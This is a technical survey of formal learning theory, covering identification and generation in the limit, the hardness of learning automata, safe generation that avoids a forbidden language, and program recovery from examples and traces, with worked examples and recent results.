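### Random sentences and real corpora

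Gold's teacher may seem an unfair model of a text corpus, since nobody arranges a corpus to mislead the learner. Suppose instead that the sentences are independent random draws. If the hidden language is A = {a, aa, aaa, …} and a string of n a's has probability 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that 100 draws contain only a and aa is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. A learner given these probabilities can treat the absence of aaa as strong evidence that the language is finite.

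In 1969 James Horning showed that a learner can use this type of evidence to identify probabilistic context-free grammars, in which each rule has a fixed probability of use. Angluin extended the result in 1988 to other families of distributions that a program can list and compute. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi outline a related result, in which a learner recovers the exact probabilistic model behind a wide class of languages from samples alone.

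These results depend on knowing which distributions are possible. If A can come with any probabilities, strings longer than aa might have a total probability of one in a billion, and a learner could then tell almost nothing from 100 draws about whether such strings exist. A distribution can even have the same effect as Gold's teacher, by making each string so much rarer than the one before that the learner sees only the first few for a very long time. Angluin proved in 1988 that, with unrestricted distributions, exactly the same classes are identifiable from random draws as from a hostile teacher's examples. Charikar and colleagues report from earlier work that, for those classes, the probability of a wrong guess can fall exponentially with the number of examples. For all other classes, no learner can guarantee that this probability falls to zero.

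In some settings, the order does matter. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, require that changing any one example only slightly changes the probabilities of the learner's outputs. This privacy requirement doesn't affect which classes can be identified from random draws, but with a hostile teacher, it rules out identifying any class that contains two infinite languages, one inside the other.

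The hostile order is thus a better model of a corpus than it looks, if we know nothing about how rare the rare sentences are. In practice people know something about this, so there is reason to be more optimistic than Gold's theorem suggests. But his model also makes learning easier in some ways, because it assumes endless, error-free data in which every sentence eventually appears. A filtered corpus violates the last assumption, but a learner may still recover what was removed. Clark and Eyraud's algorithm would recover all of aⁿcbⁿ from c and acb even if every longer string were missing.

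### Labels and questions

Gold's theorem does not apply when the learner also sees non-sentences labelled as such. If the teacher goes through all possible strings and labels each as in the language or not, a learner can identify any class whose members can be listed. It always guesses the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language listed before the true one differs from it on some string, and is ruled out by the time that string is labelled. All regular and all context-free languages can be identified this way. A learner can also get around the theorem if it sees traces of the machine that recognises the sentences.

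Going through a list of candidate grammars can take a very long time. A learner that can ask questions can learn regular languages much faster. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the L\* algorithm, in which the learner uses membership queries about single strings and equivalence queries about whole automata.

Suppose the hidden language consists of all strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. A two-state automaton recognises it, and L\* finds it as follows.

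1. The learner asks about the empty string, a and b. The answers are yes, no and yes. The empty string and a must lead to different states, because one is in the language and the other is not. So far b looks the same as the empty string.
2. The learner asks about the two ways of extending a. The answer is yes for aa and no for ab, so aa looks like the empty string and ab looks like a. No new state is necessary.
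3. The learner builds an automaton in which a switches between the two states and b changes nothing. It submits this in an equivalence query, and the answer is yes.

That took five membership queries and one equivalence query. Larger automata usually require counterexamples. If the number of a's had to be a multiple of three, the answer would be no for both a and aa, and the learner would at first assign them to the same state. The resulting automaton would wrongly reject aaa. This counterexample shows that a and aa need separate states, because adding one more a to aa gives a string in the language, while adding one to a does not.

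Each failed equivalence query adds at least one state to the hypothesis, so L\* never needs more equivalence queries than the true automaton has states. The number of membership queries is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. If the number of states is unknown, membership queries alone can't identify the automaton, because some larger automaton always matches it on every string tested so far but differs on another.

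### Automata from random examples

Even labelled examples may not be enough in practice for a learner that cannot ask questions. There are 100²⁰⁰ · 2¹⁰⁰ ways to build an automaton with 100 states and a two-letter alphabet, since each state needs a next state for each letter and either accepts or rejects. By the finite-class bound, about 20,000 random labelled strings are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, but the learner still has to find an automaton that fits them. Berwick and Pilato cite Gold's 1978 result that finding an automaton with at most n states that agrees with a given set of labelled strings is NP-complete.

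A learner might still predict well with some other kind of hypothesis, such as a larger automaton or a neural network. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, give strong evidence against this. They prove that any polynomial-time PAC learner for finite automata, whatever form its hypotheses take, could be used to break RSA and to factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4). This holds even for automata without loops.

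The proof works because an attacker can produce the training examples without the secret key. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, N and e. The attacker picks a random message x, computes its encrypted form y = xᵉ mod N, and labels y with the last bit of x. A learner trained on these pairs could predict the last bit of a message from its encrypted form alone, and cryptographers know how to use such predictions to recover the whole message.

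The proof must also show that a fairly small automaton can compute the label. Decrypting y directly is too hard for such an automaton, so each example also lists y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, modulo N, which anyone can compute from y. Decryption then only requires multiplying the right entries together. The example repeats this list many times so that an automaton with little memory can read the relevant part on each pass. The secret key determines the automaton's arrows.

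L\* learns the same automata efficiently, so the difficulty comes from relying on random examples. But Kearns and Valiant's result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the automata behind ordinary text are hard to learn.

### More than one guess

Several recent results concern goals weaker than identification. Charikar and colleagues let the learner give a list of k guesses at each step and require only that, from some point on, every list contains the right language. They prove that a class of languages can be learned this way if and only if it is a union of k classes that are each identifiable with one guess per step.

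Two guesses are enough for the class in Gold's proof, namely the set of strings seen so far and A. Two are also enough for the class made up of the set of all integers and every set missing exactly one integer. One guess is always the full set. For the other, the learner finds the first number in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on that hasn't appeared, and guesses that only this number is missing. If the class also includes every set missing exactly two integers, two guesses are no longer enough, but three are.

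The theorem also implies that no fixed number of guesses is enough for the regular languages. The languages that contain all but finitely many strings are all regular. Suppose that k identifiable classes cover them. The language of all strings belongs to one of these classes and has a tell-tale set there, so any smaller language that contains this set must belong to one of the other k − 1 classes. Removing one string outside the tell-tale set gives such a language, and the same argument applies to it, as long as each later removal also keeps all the earlier tell-tale sets. After k rounds, the remaining language cannot belong to any of the classes.

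In ordinary classification, letting the learner output a list of guesses doesn't make more classes learnable, because the learner can already test each guess on fresh labelled examples and keep the best. A learner that sees only positive examples can't rule out a guess that is too large this way, because every sentence in the correct language also fits a guess that contains that language plus extra sentences.

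### Pairs and imperfect data

Li and colleagues study a learner that receives pairs of strings. Exactly one string in each pair belongs to the language, but the learner isn't told which, and every string of the language eventually appears in some pair. They prove that a class is identifiable from such pairs if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Every language has a tell-tale set.
- Any two languages, neither of which contains the other, have at least one string in common and together contain all possible strings.

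The second condition excludes most pairs of ordinary grammars, because there are usually strings that neither generates. In the simplest failure, two languages have no strings in common, and every pair of strings the learner sees contains one from each, so the learner can never tell which language is the target.

Pairs can still be more useful than sentences when the data contain errors. For the languages that lack exactly one number, a teacher who may give one false sentence can list all the numbers, and this list fits every candidate equally well. Every correct pair, however, must include the missing number, so a learner can find it by counting, for each number, the pairs that don't include it. This works for any finite number of false pairs.

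In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) drop the assumption that the data come from a language in the class. The examples are drawn at random from an arbitrary distribution, which could include typing errors or sentences from another language. The learner looks for the language in the class that leaves out the smallest share of new examples. If one achieves the smallest possible share, the learner's expected excess over that minimum can fall almost exponentially with the number of examples, even for classes that are not identifiable in Gold's sense.

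If the languages in the class approach the best possible share but none reaches it, there may be no guaranteed rate. This happens, for example, when every candidate is finite and the data come from an infinite language. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju construct a class for which, whatever rate is chosen in advance, every learner improves more slowly than that on some distribution.

If the class includes the language of all strings, a learner can meet this goal by always guessing that language, which leaves nothing out. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore consider a stricter version, in which no smaller candidate may fit as well as the learner's guess. They prove that a learner can achieve this at an almost exponential rate if at least one of the best-fitting languages has a tell-tale set whose strings can all occur in the data. They also construct a class in which every language has a tell-tale set,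 but any deterministic learner that succeeds whenever this condition holds fails on some distribution that violates it.

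## Can a learner produce correct sentences without identifying the grammar?

Every goal in the previous section requires the learner to name a language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan require it only to produce sentences. As in Gold's game, a teacher reveals the strings of a hidden language K, but after each one the learner outputs a string of its own. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to K and hasn't yet appeared among the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this generation in the limit.

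They prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The languages must be infinite because the learner would run out of new strings in a finite one. The algorithm only needs a way to check whether a string belongs to a candidate language. The infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages are both countable collections, although no learner can identify either class from positive examples.

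### Being right without knowing it

Suppose each candidate is a set of evenly spaced integers that either goes up forever from some starting point or extends forever in both directions. After seeing 7 and 12, the learner knows that 17, 22, 27 and so on belong to K, because the step must divide 5. It can output these numbers without knowing whether K has a lowest member. It may never find that out, which is why no learner can identify this class.

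Now suppose that every candidate runs upward in regular steps from a starting point and also includes some finite set of exceptions. No new number is certain any more, since all the examples so far might be exceptions. A learner can still succeed by adding the gap between the two largest numbers it has seen to the largest one, so that 3, 40 and 45 lead to 50. Eventually all the exceptions will have appeared and the two largest numbers will both come from the regular steps. Every output after that is correct, but the learner can't tell when it has reached that point.

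### Retreating to smaller candidates

For collections in general, a learner cannot rely on generating from the first candidate in the numbered list that fits the examples. If a candidate listed before K contains all of K and more, no example will ever rule it out.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm favours small candidates instead. At step t it considers the first t candidates on the list and discards any that lack at least one of the examples. A remaining candidate is critical if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it. The algorithm outputs the first new string from the last critical candidate.

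Here is a small nested family to try it on. Candidate 1 is the set of all positive whole numbers. Candidate 2 contains only the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Each later candidate adds the smallest number missing from the one before, so candidate 3 adds 2, candidate 4 adds 3, and candidate 5 adds 5. Suppose K is candidate 1 and the teacher counts upward from 1.

| Step | Examples so far | Last critical candidate | Output |
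|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all numbers | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | all numbers | 3 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | all numbers | 4 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | squares, 2, 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | squares, 2, 3, 5 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 to 9 | squares, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 16 |

Every output is correct, but from step 4 on the learner works from a candidate that is too small. No method could have identified K, the set of all numbers, because every finite set of numbers also fits one of the smaller candidates, so K has no tell-tale set. If K is instead the set of squares and the teacher shows 1, 4, 9 and so on, the first output, 2, is wrong and all later outputs are right.

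The general proof is short. Let K be number z on the list. An earlier candidate that lacks some string of K drops out when that string appears. The earlier candidates that survive all contain K, so K is critical from then on. Any critical candidate further down the list must, by definition, be contained in K. The last critical candidate is therefore K or a subset of K, and all its strings are correct. (No program can compare infinite sets directly, so the full algorithm compares only their first m strings and raises m as it goes.)

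The theorem doesn't extend to every uncountable collection. If every infinite set of strings is a candidate, the teacher can defeat any learner by never showing a string that the learner has already output. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, with a computer-checked proof. Each language must be assigned a finite set of its own strings, called a witness. The witnesses must be chosen so that, at any moment, the languages that contain all the examples so far and whose witnesses have appeared in full have infinitely many strings in common. Unlike a tell-tale set, a witness doesn't have to rule out smaller candidates, so several languages can remain possible forever as long as they share infinitely many strings.

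### The loss of breadth

In the run above, the learner outputs only 1,001 of the first million numbers, namely 2, 3 and the squares from 4 upward. This share falls towards zero as the range grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model generates only a small part of what it should produce.

To study how much of a language K a learner can produce, researchers have it output, at each step, the set of all strings it might produce. A learner has exact breadth if, from some point on, this set contains every unseen string of K and nothing outside K. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that exact breadth is impossible for most collections of languages, even when the examples are drawn at random, for a large class of learners that includes models predicting one token at a time. In *Exploring Facets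 of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2025) constructed a collection for which no learner of any kind can achieve a related form of full coverage.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), by the same three researchers as the first result, proves for all learners that exact breadth is possible if and only if the collection is identifiable. If the collection is identifiable, a learner that has identified K can output all of it. Conversely, if a learner achieves exact breadth, the examples so far and its output set together make up exactly K, so anyone who could inspect the whole set could identify K.

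Approximate breadth, which allows the learner to leave out finitely many strings, is somewhat easier. For this, every language L must have a finite set of strings such that any smaller candidate containing the set lacks only finitely many strings of L. The family of squares fails this condition because each smaller candidate lacks infinitely many numbers. The regular languages also fail it.

One unidentifiable collection that meets the condition consists of the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. The learner goes through the integers in a fixed order, leaves out the first one that hasn't appeared in the examples, and outputs all the other unseen integers. If the target set K lacks an integer, the learner eventually leaves out that one permanently. If K contains every integer, the omitted integer keeps changing, but the learner omits only one at a time. Kalavasis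 and colleagues prove that this endless changing is unavoidable, because if the output set must eventually stop changing, approximate breadth is possible only for identifiable collections.

Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measured coverage over the learner's whole run instead of at a single moment. They listed the strings of K in a fixed order and took the share of the first n that the learner ever outputs. The lower density is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that achieves a lower density of 1/2 for every countable collection, according to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026). No algorithm can guarantee more, because the teacher may show half the strings before the learner can output them. A learner can thus cover a large part of a language over time without identifying it.

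Full coverage also becomes possible when the learner sees negative examples as well as positive ones. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such a learner can achieve exact breadth for every countable collection. They suggest that feedback after a language model's initial training may help similarly, because it marks some outputs as wrong.

### What outputs reveal about the latent

All the outputs in the table are correct, but the learner was working from one wrong candidate after another. Someone who checked only the outputs could wrongly conclude that it had inferred K. Breadth would be much better evidence, since a learner that can produce all of K and nothing else has in effect identified it, but no finite number of outputs can establish breadth.

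A rule can affect a learner that can't state it. The learner that saw 7 and 12 can't identify which set they came from, but the examples still determine its next output. If it had seen 7 and 13, it would have continued with 19. Similarly, language models in *Connecting the Dots* reproduced functions they couldn't reliably identify. So if someone has removed every statement of a rule from the training data, a model's failure to state the rule doesn't show that the rule has no effect on its behaviour.

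### How many examples generation can take

Generation in the limit places no bound on how many examples a learner may need before all its output is correct. For a finite collection of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some fixed number of distinct examples is enough, whatever the target language and the order of the examples. For infinite countable collections, Charikar and Pabbaraju, and independently Li, Raman and Tewari, showed that the number may depend on the target language K but needn't depend on the order.

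Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, asked how many examples a learner needs to guarantee a correct output when the collection of candidates is finite. Suppose some of the candidates have only finitely many strings in common, and the teacher has shown exactly those strings. Any new string is then missing from at least one of these candidates, so no output is guaranteed to be correct. The number of examples needed is one more than the size of the largest finite overlap.

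Two languages with simple rules can share many strings. Suppose both use an alphabet of ten symbols, numbered 1 to 10. In the first language, each odd-numbered symbol occurs at most once and each even-numbered symbol at least once. The second language reverses these two conditions. A string belongs to both languages only if it contains each symbol exactly once, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 such strings. A learner could see all of them and still have no new string that is sure to be correct, although one more distinct example would identify the language.

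For regular languages in general, the numbers can be far larger. If a collection consists of N languages over a two-letter alphabet, and an automaton with s states recognises each, then

2^(s^N)

examples are always enough. The reason is that running all N automata side by side amounts to running one automaton with s^N states, and if that automaton accepts only finitely many strings, they must all be shorter than its number of states. For four automata with ten states each, the bound is a number with 3,011 digits. Arenas and colleagues also construct collections that really do need a double-exponential number of examples. Angluin's pattern languages are identifiable, but a collection of two of them can still need exponentially many examples in the length of the longer pattern.

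For context-free languages, no program can compute from the grammars how many examples are enough for a learner to produce correct sentences, even when there are only two grammars. The proof turns a program into a pair of grammars, and the strings that both generate are complete records of the program's run. One grammar checks the odd-numbered steps and the other checks the even-numbered ones. Each step in the record ends with either of two separators, so a program that halts after t steps produces 2^t shared strings. A bound on the number of examples would therefore give a bound on t, and anyone who could compute it could solve the halting problem by running the program for that many steps.

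These are worst cases in which the teacher shows only strings from the overlap. In ordinary text, a sentence that distinguishes two grammars may appear early. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be feasible in practice if the finite overlaps between real candidate languages are small, but nobody has measured them.

### Limited memory and false examples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can consult every example it has seen, while a trained language model doesn't keep its full training data. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) proves that generation is possible with no memory. At each step, the learner sees one example, outputs an infinite set of strings and forgets the example. For every countable collection of languages, these sets eventually contain only strings of the target language K, provided no example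 recurs infinitely often.

The following rule is enough. Let the current example be number m in a fixed list of all strings. The rule starts with the set of all strings and goes in order through those of the first m candidates that contain the example. It intersects the set with each one, skipping any candidate that would leave only finitely many strings. The rule can skip K only if the example lies in one of finitely many finite intersections of K with earlier candidates. Those examples eventually stop appearing, and after that every set the rule produces is contained in K.

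Limited memory does reduce the breadth a learner can guarantee. With five candidate languages, a learner without memory can guarantee only that its set covers at least one sixth of K at infinitely many steps. Remembering the latest thousand examples doesn't improve this guarantee, because the teacher can put long stretches of uninformative examples between the useful ones. If the learner can choose which examples to keep, the guarantee rises to one third with one example, one half with two, and a density of 1 with three. For infinite collections of languages in general, a learner with bounded memory can't guarantee any positive share of K.

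The main theorem still holds if only finitely many examples are false. When infinitely many are false, generation is possible for all countable collections if and only if the share of false examples tends to zero, according to a result cited by Li and Zhang (2026) in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a corpus in which the share of wrong sentences stays at 1%. Li and Zhang study learners that must succeed after a number of examples that doesn't depend on their order. A single false example makes this impossible for some uncountable collections, but any collection that can tolerate one false example can tolerate any fixed number of them.

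### Avoiding a forbidden language

Developers want a model to produce correct text and avoid harmful text. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this with a second hidden language H, which contains the harmful strings. The teacher shows labelled examples of K and H, and the learner must eventually output only new strings that are in K but not in H. If there are only finitely many such strings, or none, it must eventually stay silent.

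They prove that no learner can do this for all countable collections, even if it can check whether any given candidate for K lies entirely within any given candidate for H. To illustrate the difficulty with the family of squares, let K be the set of all positive numbers, which the learner knows, and let H be any candidate in the family.

1. The teacher picks one of the smaller candidates and shows its members as forbidden until the learner outputs a number outside it.
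2. The teacher then marks that number as forbidden too, along with the smallest number not yet marked, and moves to a larger candidate that includes both.
3. If the learner at some point stops producing permitted numbers, the teacher stays with the current candidate, and the learner fails because infinitely many permitted numbers remain.
4. If the learner never stops, the teacher eventually forbids every number, and the learner fails because it should have fallen silent.

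Anastasopoulos and colleagues also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification, but their argument has a gap. A safe generator could reveal which candidates contain which others, and they claim that a learner could then identify K by always guessing the smallest candidate that fits. However, the learner in the table already works from the smallest candidate that fits and never identifies K. The paper's separate impossibility proof doesn't rely on this step.

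Safe generation is always possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The learner then chooses a small candidate for K, as before, and a large one for H. Examples eventually contradict a guess at H that is too small, while a guess that is too large only keeps the learner from using some permitted sentences. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that narrow definitions of harm are easier to satisfy. A learner can easily avoid every string that contains the word "bomb", but if the forbidden language might cover all of K, the learner can't know whether any permitted strings remain.

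## Which programs can be recovered from their behaviour?

Programs that compute the same function give the same outputs, so recovering a program here means finding any program that computes the right function. Examples of inputs and outputs eventually rule out any candidate that computes a different function, whereas example sentences alone can't rule out a grammar that allows too many sentences. Recovery is still difficult because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop running.

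### Guessing the first program that fits

If the candidates form a list and every program on it halts on every input, the learner can work as it did with labelled strings, always guessing the first candidate that fits all the examples so far. This method, called learning by enumeration, comes from Gold's work in the 1960s.

Suppose the list starts with n + 1, then 2ⁿ, then the largest number of regions a circle can be cut into by joining n + 1 points on it with straight lines. The learner guesses n + 1 after seeing f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 2. It switches to 2ⁿ when it sees f(2) = 4, keeps that guess after f(3) = 8 and f(4) = 16, and drops it when f(5) is 31 instead of 32.

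As before, the learner eventually rules out every wrong program ahead of the true one, so if the true program is number z, the learner changes its guess at most z − 1 times.

But z can be enormous. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) proves that the method works and notes that the computation it needs grows faster than exponentially with the size of the target. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of symbols and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol on the tape, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With two symbols and s states there are (4s + 4)^(2s) possible tables, which is 20,736 for two states and about 7 × 10^32 for ten.

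### A function that defeats any given learner

Gold proved that no learning program can identify every total computable function, meaning every function that some program computes for all inputs. For any such learner, the proof constructs a total computable function that the learner fails to identify.

1. Show the learner f(0) = 0, f(1) = 0 and so on. The function that is always 0 is computable, so a successful learner must at some point guess a program that gives 0 for the next input as well.
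2. When it does, make the next value 1. The guess is now wrong.
3. Go back to zeros. The values so far, followed by zeros forever, are again a computable function, so the learner must again arrive at a guess that gives 0 for the next input. Make that value 1, and continue in the same way.

If the learner at some stage never arrives at such a guess, it has failed on a function that ends in zeros. Otherwise the construction gives f a value for every input, and a program can carry it out by running the learner. So f is a total computable function, and infinitely many of the learner's guesses about it are wrong. (A guess might run forever when asked for the next value. The construction therefore looks ahead along the zeros and tests many guesses in parallel until one of them answers 0.)

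The data do determine f. A learner with a list of exactly the programs that halt on every input could find f by checking each one in turn against the data, but no program can produce such a list.

### Time limits

The learner in Gold's proof can't tell a slow program from one that will never answer. Papazov and Flammarion prove that a time limit solves this problem. Suppose the learner knows that some program computes f in polynomial time, but doesn't know which polynomial. It can list all pairs of a program and a whole number c, and run each program for at most n^c + c steps on an input of length n. If the program hasn't finished by then, the pair's output counts as 0. Every pair therefore has an output for every input, and every polynomial-time function is computed by some pair, so learning by enumeration succeeds.

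A learner that knows no limit on running time in advance can still identify every total computable function if each example comes with a rough bound on how long the hidden program took. The learner runs each candidate program for that long and rejects it if the output is wrong or missing. Overestimates only make each check longer. If the bounds may also be too low by some unknown constant factor, the learner can list pairs of a program and a factor, and multiply the bounds by the factor when it checks each pair.

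Most software people use finishes within a modest time limit, so Gold's theorem about functions excludes little of practical interest. Search time rules out far more. For example, a pseudorandom function has a short, fast program, but enumeration finds it only after trying a large part of the possible keys.

### Watching the machine work

Papazov and Flammarion also consider a learner that sees more than a machine's inputs and outputs. At each step, the learner observes what the machine reads, what it writes and how it moves, but not its internal state.

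For example, a machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the right-hand end. It turns each 1 into a 0 and moves left until it meets a 0 or a blank, then turns that into a 1 and stops. For the number 1011, the learner sees this:

```
read 1, write 0, move left
read 1, write 0, move left
read 0, write 1, stop
```

The tape now holds 1100. Since the learner can see the tape, the only hidden part is the table of rules, which turns a sequence of symbols read into a sequence of actions. Such a device is a finite-state transducer, a finite automaton that also produces output. Papazov and Flammarion show that learning a computable function from such records reduces to learning a finite-state transducer from its inputs and outputs. For the adding machine, the transducer has one state and three rules, and the runs on 1011 and 111 together use all three. But the learner can't rule out other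 states that these runs didn't reach.

### Two programs that agree 47 million times

The example that distinguishes two programs can come very late. Papazov and Flammarion use two machines, Y and N, that behave identically until a third machine, T, halts. In a simple version, both take a number n and run T for n steps. Y prints 1 if T has halted and 0 otherwise, while N always prints 0.

T can be a well-known Turing machine with two symbols and five states that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Y and N then agree on every input below that number, in both their external steps and their outputs, and disagree on all other inputs. After a million examples, a learner has no basis for choosing between them, although both programs are short. With six states, the first disagreement can come far later. One six-state machine runs for more than 10^10^...^10 steps, where the tower contains fifteen tens.

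A characteristic set for a function is a finite set of examples that guarantees a correct guess, whatever other correct examples the learner sees. Clark and Eyraud's learner for substitutable languages needs only one suitable string for each grammar rule. Learning by enumeration also has characteristic sets, which need one example to rule out each wrong program earlier on the list. But Papazov and Flammarion prove that, even for functions that take only linear time, no learner has characteristic sets that a program can compute, or whose total size is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the target. This holds even if the learner sees the external steps.

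The machines Y and N show why no program can compute the sets. Suppose one could, and let m be the largest input in the sets for Y and N. If T halted after more than m steps, Y and N would give identical examples on both sets, so the learner could not tell their two different functions apart. T must therefore halt within m steps or never halt, and one could solve the halting problem by computing the sets and running T for m steps.

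The transducers inside Y and N may have few states, but the learner can't choose their input symbols, as Angluin's L\* could. The learner sees only what appears on the tape, and the symbols that would distinguish Y from N appear only when T halts.

### Weighing every program at once

Learning by enumeration relies on one candidate program at a time. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal learner that instead keeps every program that fits the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. The programs are strings of bits in a language where no program is the beginning of another, and each one prints a sequence of bits. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, and the weights add up to at most 1. To predict the next bit, the learner takes the programs whose output matches the data so far, compares the total weight of those that continue with 0 and those that continue with 1, and predicts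 the bit with more weight.

This gives a simple bound on its mistakes. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that are now out. After M mistakes, at most 2^−M is left. But if the true program has ℓ bits, its own weight of 2^−ℓ always remains, so

2^−ℓ ≤ 2^−M, and therefore M ≤ ℓ.

If a 300-bit program prints the binary digits of π, this learner makes at most 300 mistakes on the whole infinite sequence. For random data, suppose a K-bit program computes the true probability of each next bit. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of the squared errors in the learner's probabilities, over the entire sequence, is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K, or about 0.35K.

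The length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most the length of a translator, which is constant but may well exceed the length of the hidden program. The bound also applies only to prediction. The learner predicts almost all of the first 47 million bits correctly, but the ratio between the weights of Y and N stays the same throughout those bits.

No program can carry out Solomonoff's method, because it would again have to solve the halting problem, this time to determine which programs will eventually print another bit and which will run forever without printing one. A program can approach each total from below by running more and more candidates for longer and longer, but it can never compute how much weight is still missing.

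A more sophisticated program can't match the guarantee either. For any program that always predicts a next bit, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, even though a program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate it.

### What Levin's search costs

In the 1970s Leonid Levin described a search that a computer can actually run. It looks for any program that reproduces the examples, and it gives short programs more time. In round k, it runs every program of length ℓ ≤ k for 2^(k−ℓ) steps. Since the weights 2^−ℓ add up to at most 1, the whole round takes at most 2^k steps. A program of ℓ bits that reproduces the examples in t steps will finish in the first round for which 2^k ≥ 2^ℓ · t. Ignoring the work of switching between programs, all the rounds up to that point take fewer than

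4 · 2^ℓ · t steps.

Each extra bit in the program doubles the maximum search time. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the search takes up to 50 days for a 30-bit program that needs a million steps, and up to 150 million years for a 60-bit program that needs the same number of steps.

The search may return a different program that also fits the examples. In the 30-bit case, any program it returns has at most 50 bits. By the finite-class bound, 786 independent examples are therefore enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, provided the hidden program can reproduce them all within its million steps.

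### Full traces of a machine

Traces also help with learning languages. By Gold's theorem, positive examples alone are not enough to identify even the class of regular languages. In *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (Peng, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026), the learner receives each sentence with a trace of the machine that accepts it. For a finite automaton, the trace is the sequence of states it passes through. For a Turing machine, it also includes the tape's contents and the machine's position on it at every step. With perfect traces, a learner can identify every language that a Turing machine recognises.

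A machine has only finitely many rules, and each trace shows the rules used for one sentence. The learner can guess the machine made up of all the rules it has seen. Once every rule that any sentence uses has appeared, the guess is right and never changes again.

Suppose the teacher in Gold's proof about languages shows the string aa with the trace 1, 2, 2. The second a took the automaton from state 2 back to state 2. This can repeat any number of times, so the language is infinite. If the trace is 1, 2, 3 instead, aa might still be the longest string in the language.

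Peng and colleagues also study incomplete traces that contain errors, and establish how much error a learner can tolerate for different classes of languages.

### Labels on every beginning

Full traces reveal a machine's internal states, which ordinary text doesn't show. In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) prove that automata with at most n states are identifiable from positive examples with labels that depend only on the language. For each prefix of an example sentence, the labels show whether it is already a complete sentence and which symbols can come next. A language model can supply such labels because common ways of sampling from it allow only certain tokens at each step.

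The labels on a single example can reveal an entire rule. The club's admission rule can require any of 1,000 attributes to be true or false, and each member can be written as a string of 1,000 bits. If the rule requires the second attribute to be true, the label after the first bit shows that 0 can't come next. The labels on one member's string therefore reveal every requirement. With ordinary yes-or-no labels, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

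For automata in general, however, learning stays as hard as breaking RSA, as Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*. (In a workshop paper two years earlier they had argued that fast learning was possible, but they later found that this was wrong.)

Their proof makes nearly all the labels useless. Let A be a hidden automaton that accepts some n-bit strings. A second automaton, with at most n + 1 more states than A, reads (n + 1)-bit strings. It accepts every n-bit string u followed by 1, and accepts u followed by 0 only if A accepts u.

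- Before the first n bits are complete, either symbol can always come next and no beginning is a sentence, so these labels are the same for every string.
- After the first n bits, 1 can always come next, but 0 can come next only if A accepts u.

The only informative label is thus A's answer for u, and anyone with an ordinary labelled example can fill in the others. So a fast learner for these richly labelled sentences could also learn quickly from ordinary labels, and Kearns and Valiant showed that such a learner could break RSA. The result holds for any kind of learner, including a neural network trained to predict the labels. Adding non-sentences with the same labels doesn't help.

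A typical automaton may be much easier to learn than the ones in the proof. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) gives a fast method for learning randomly chosen automata from just one label per word.

### Traces with few symbols

For an alphabet of k letters, the label on each prefix of a string has k + 1 bits, so 26 letters give about 134 million possible labels. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, prove that k + 1 different labels are enough, which is 27 for 26 letters. Their theorem covers every countable collection of languages, including those that no machine recognises.

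The mark after each beginning x of a sentence in the language L is a number:

c(x) = (1 if x is itself in L, otherwise 0) + (how many different letters can come next).

Here are the traces for three of the languages in Gold's proof. The first number in each trace is the mark before any letter.

| Language | Trace of a | Trace of aa |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1, 1 | not in the language |
| {a, aa} | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1 |
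| {a, aa, aaa, …} | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |

A trace that ends in 1 shows that the string can't continue, so the teacher can no longer present a finite language in a way that also fits the infinite one.

The rule works in general because enlarging a language never lowers a mark. Suppose the learner's guess L′ contains the true language L plus an extra string z.

1. If z is the beginning of a sentence in L, the mark after z is lower for L than for L′, because only L′ has z as a complete sentence.
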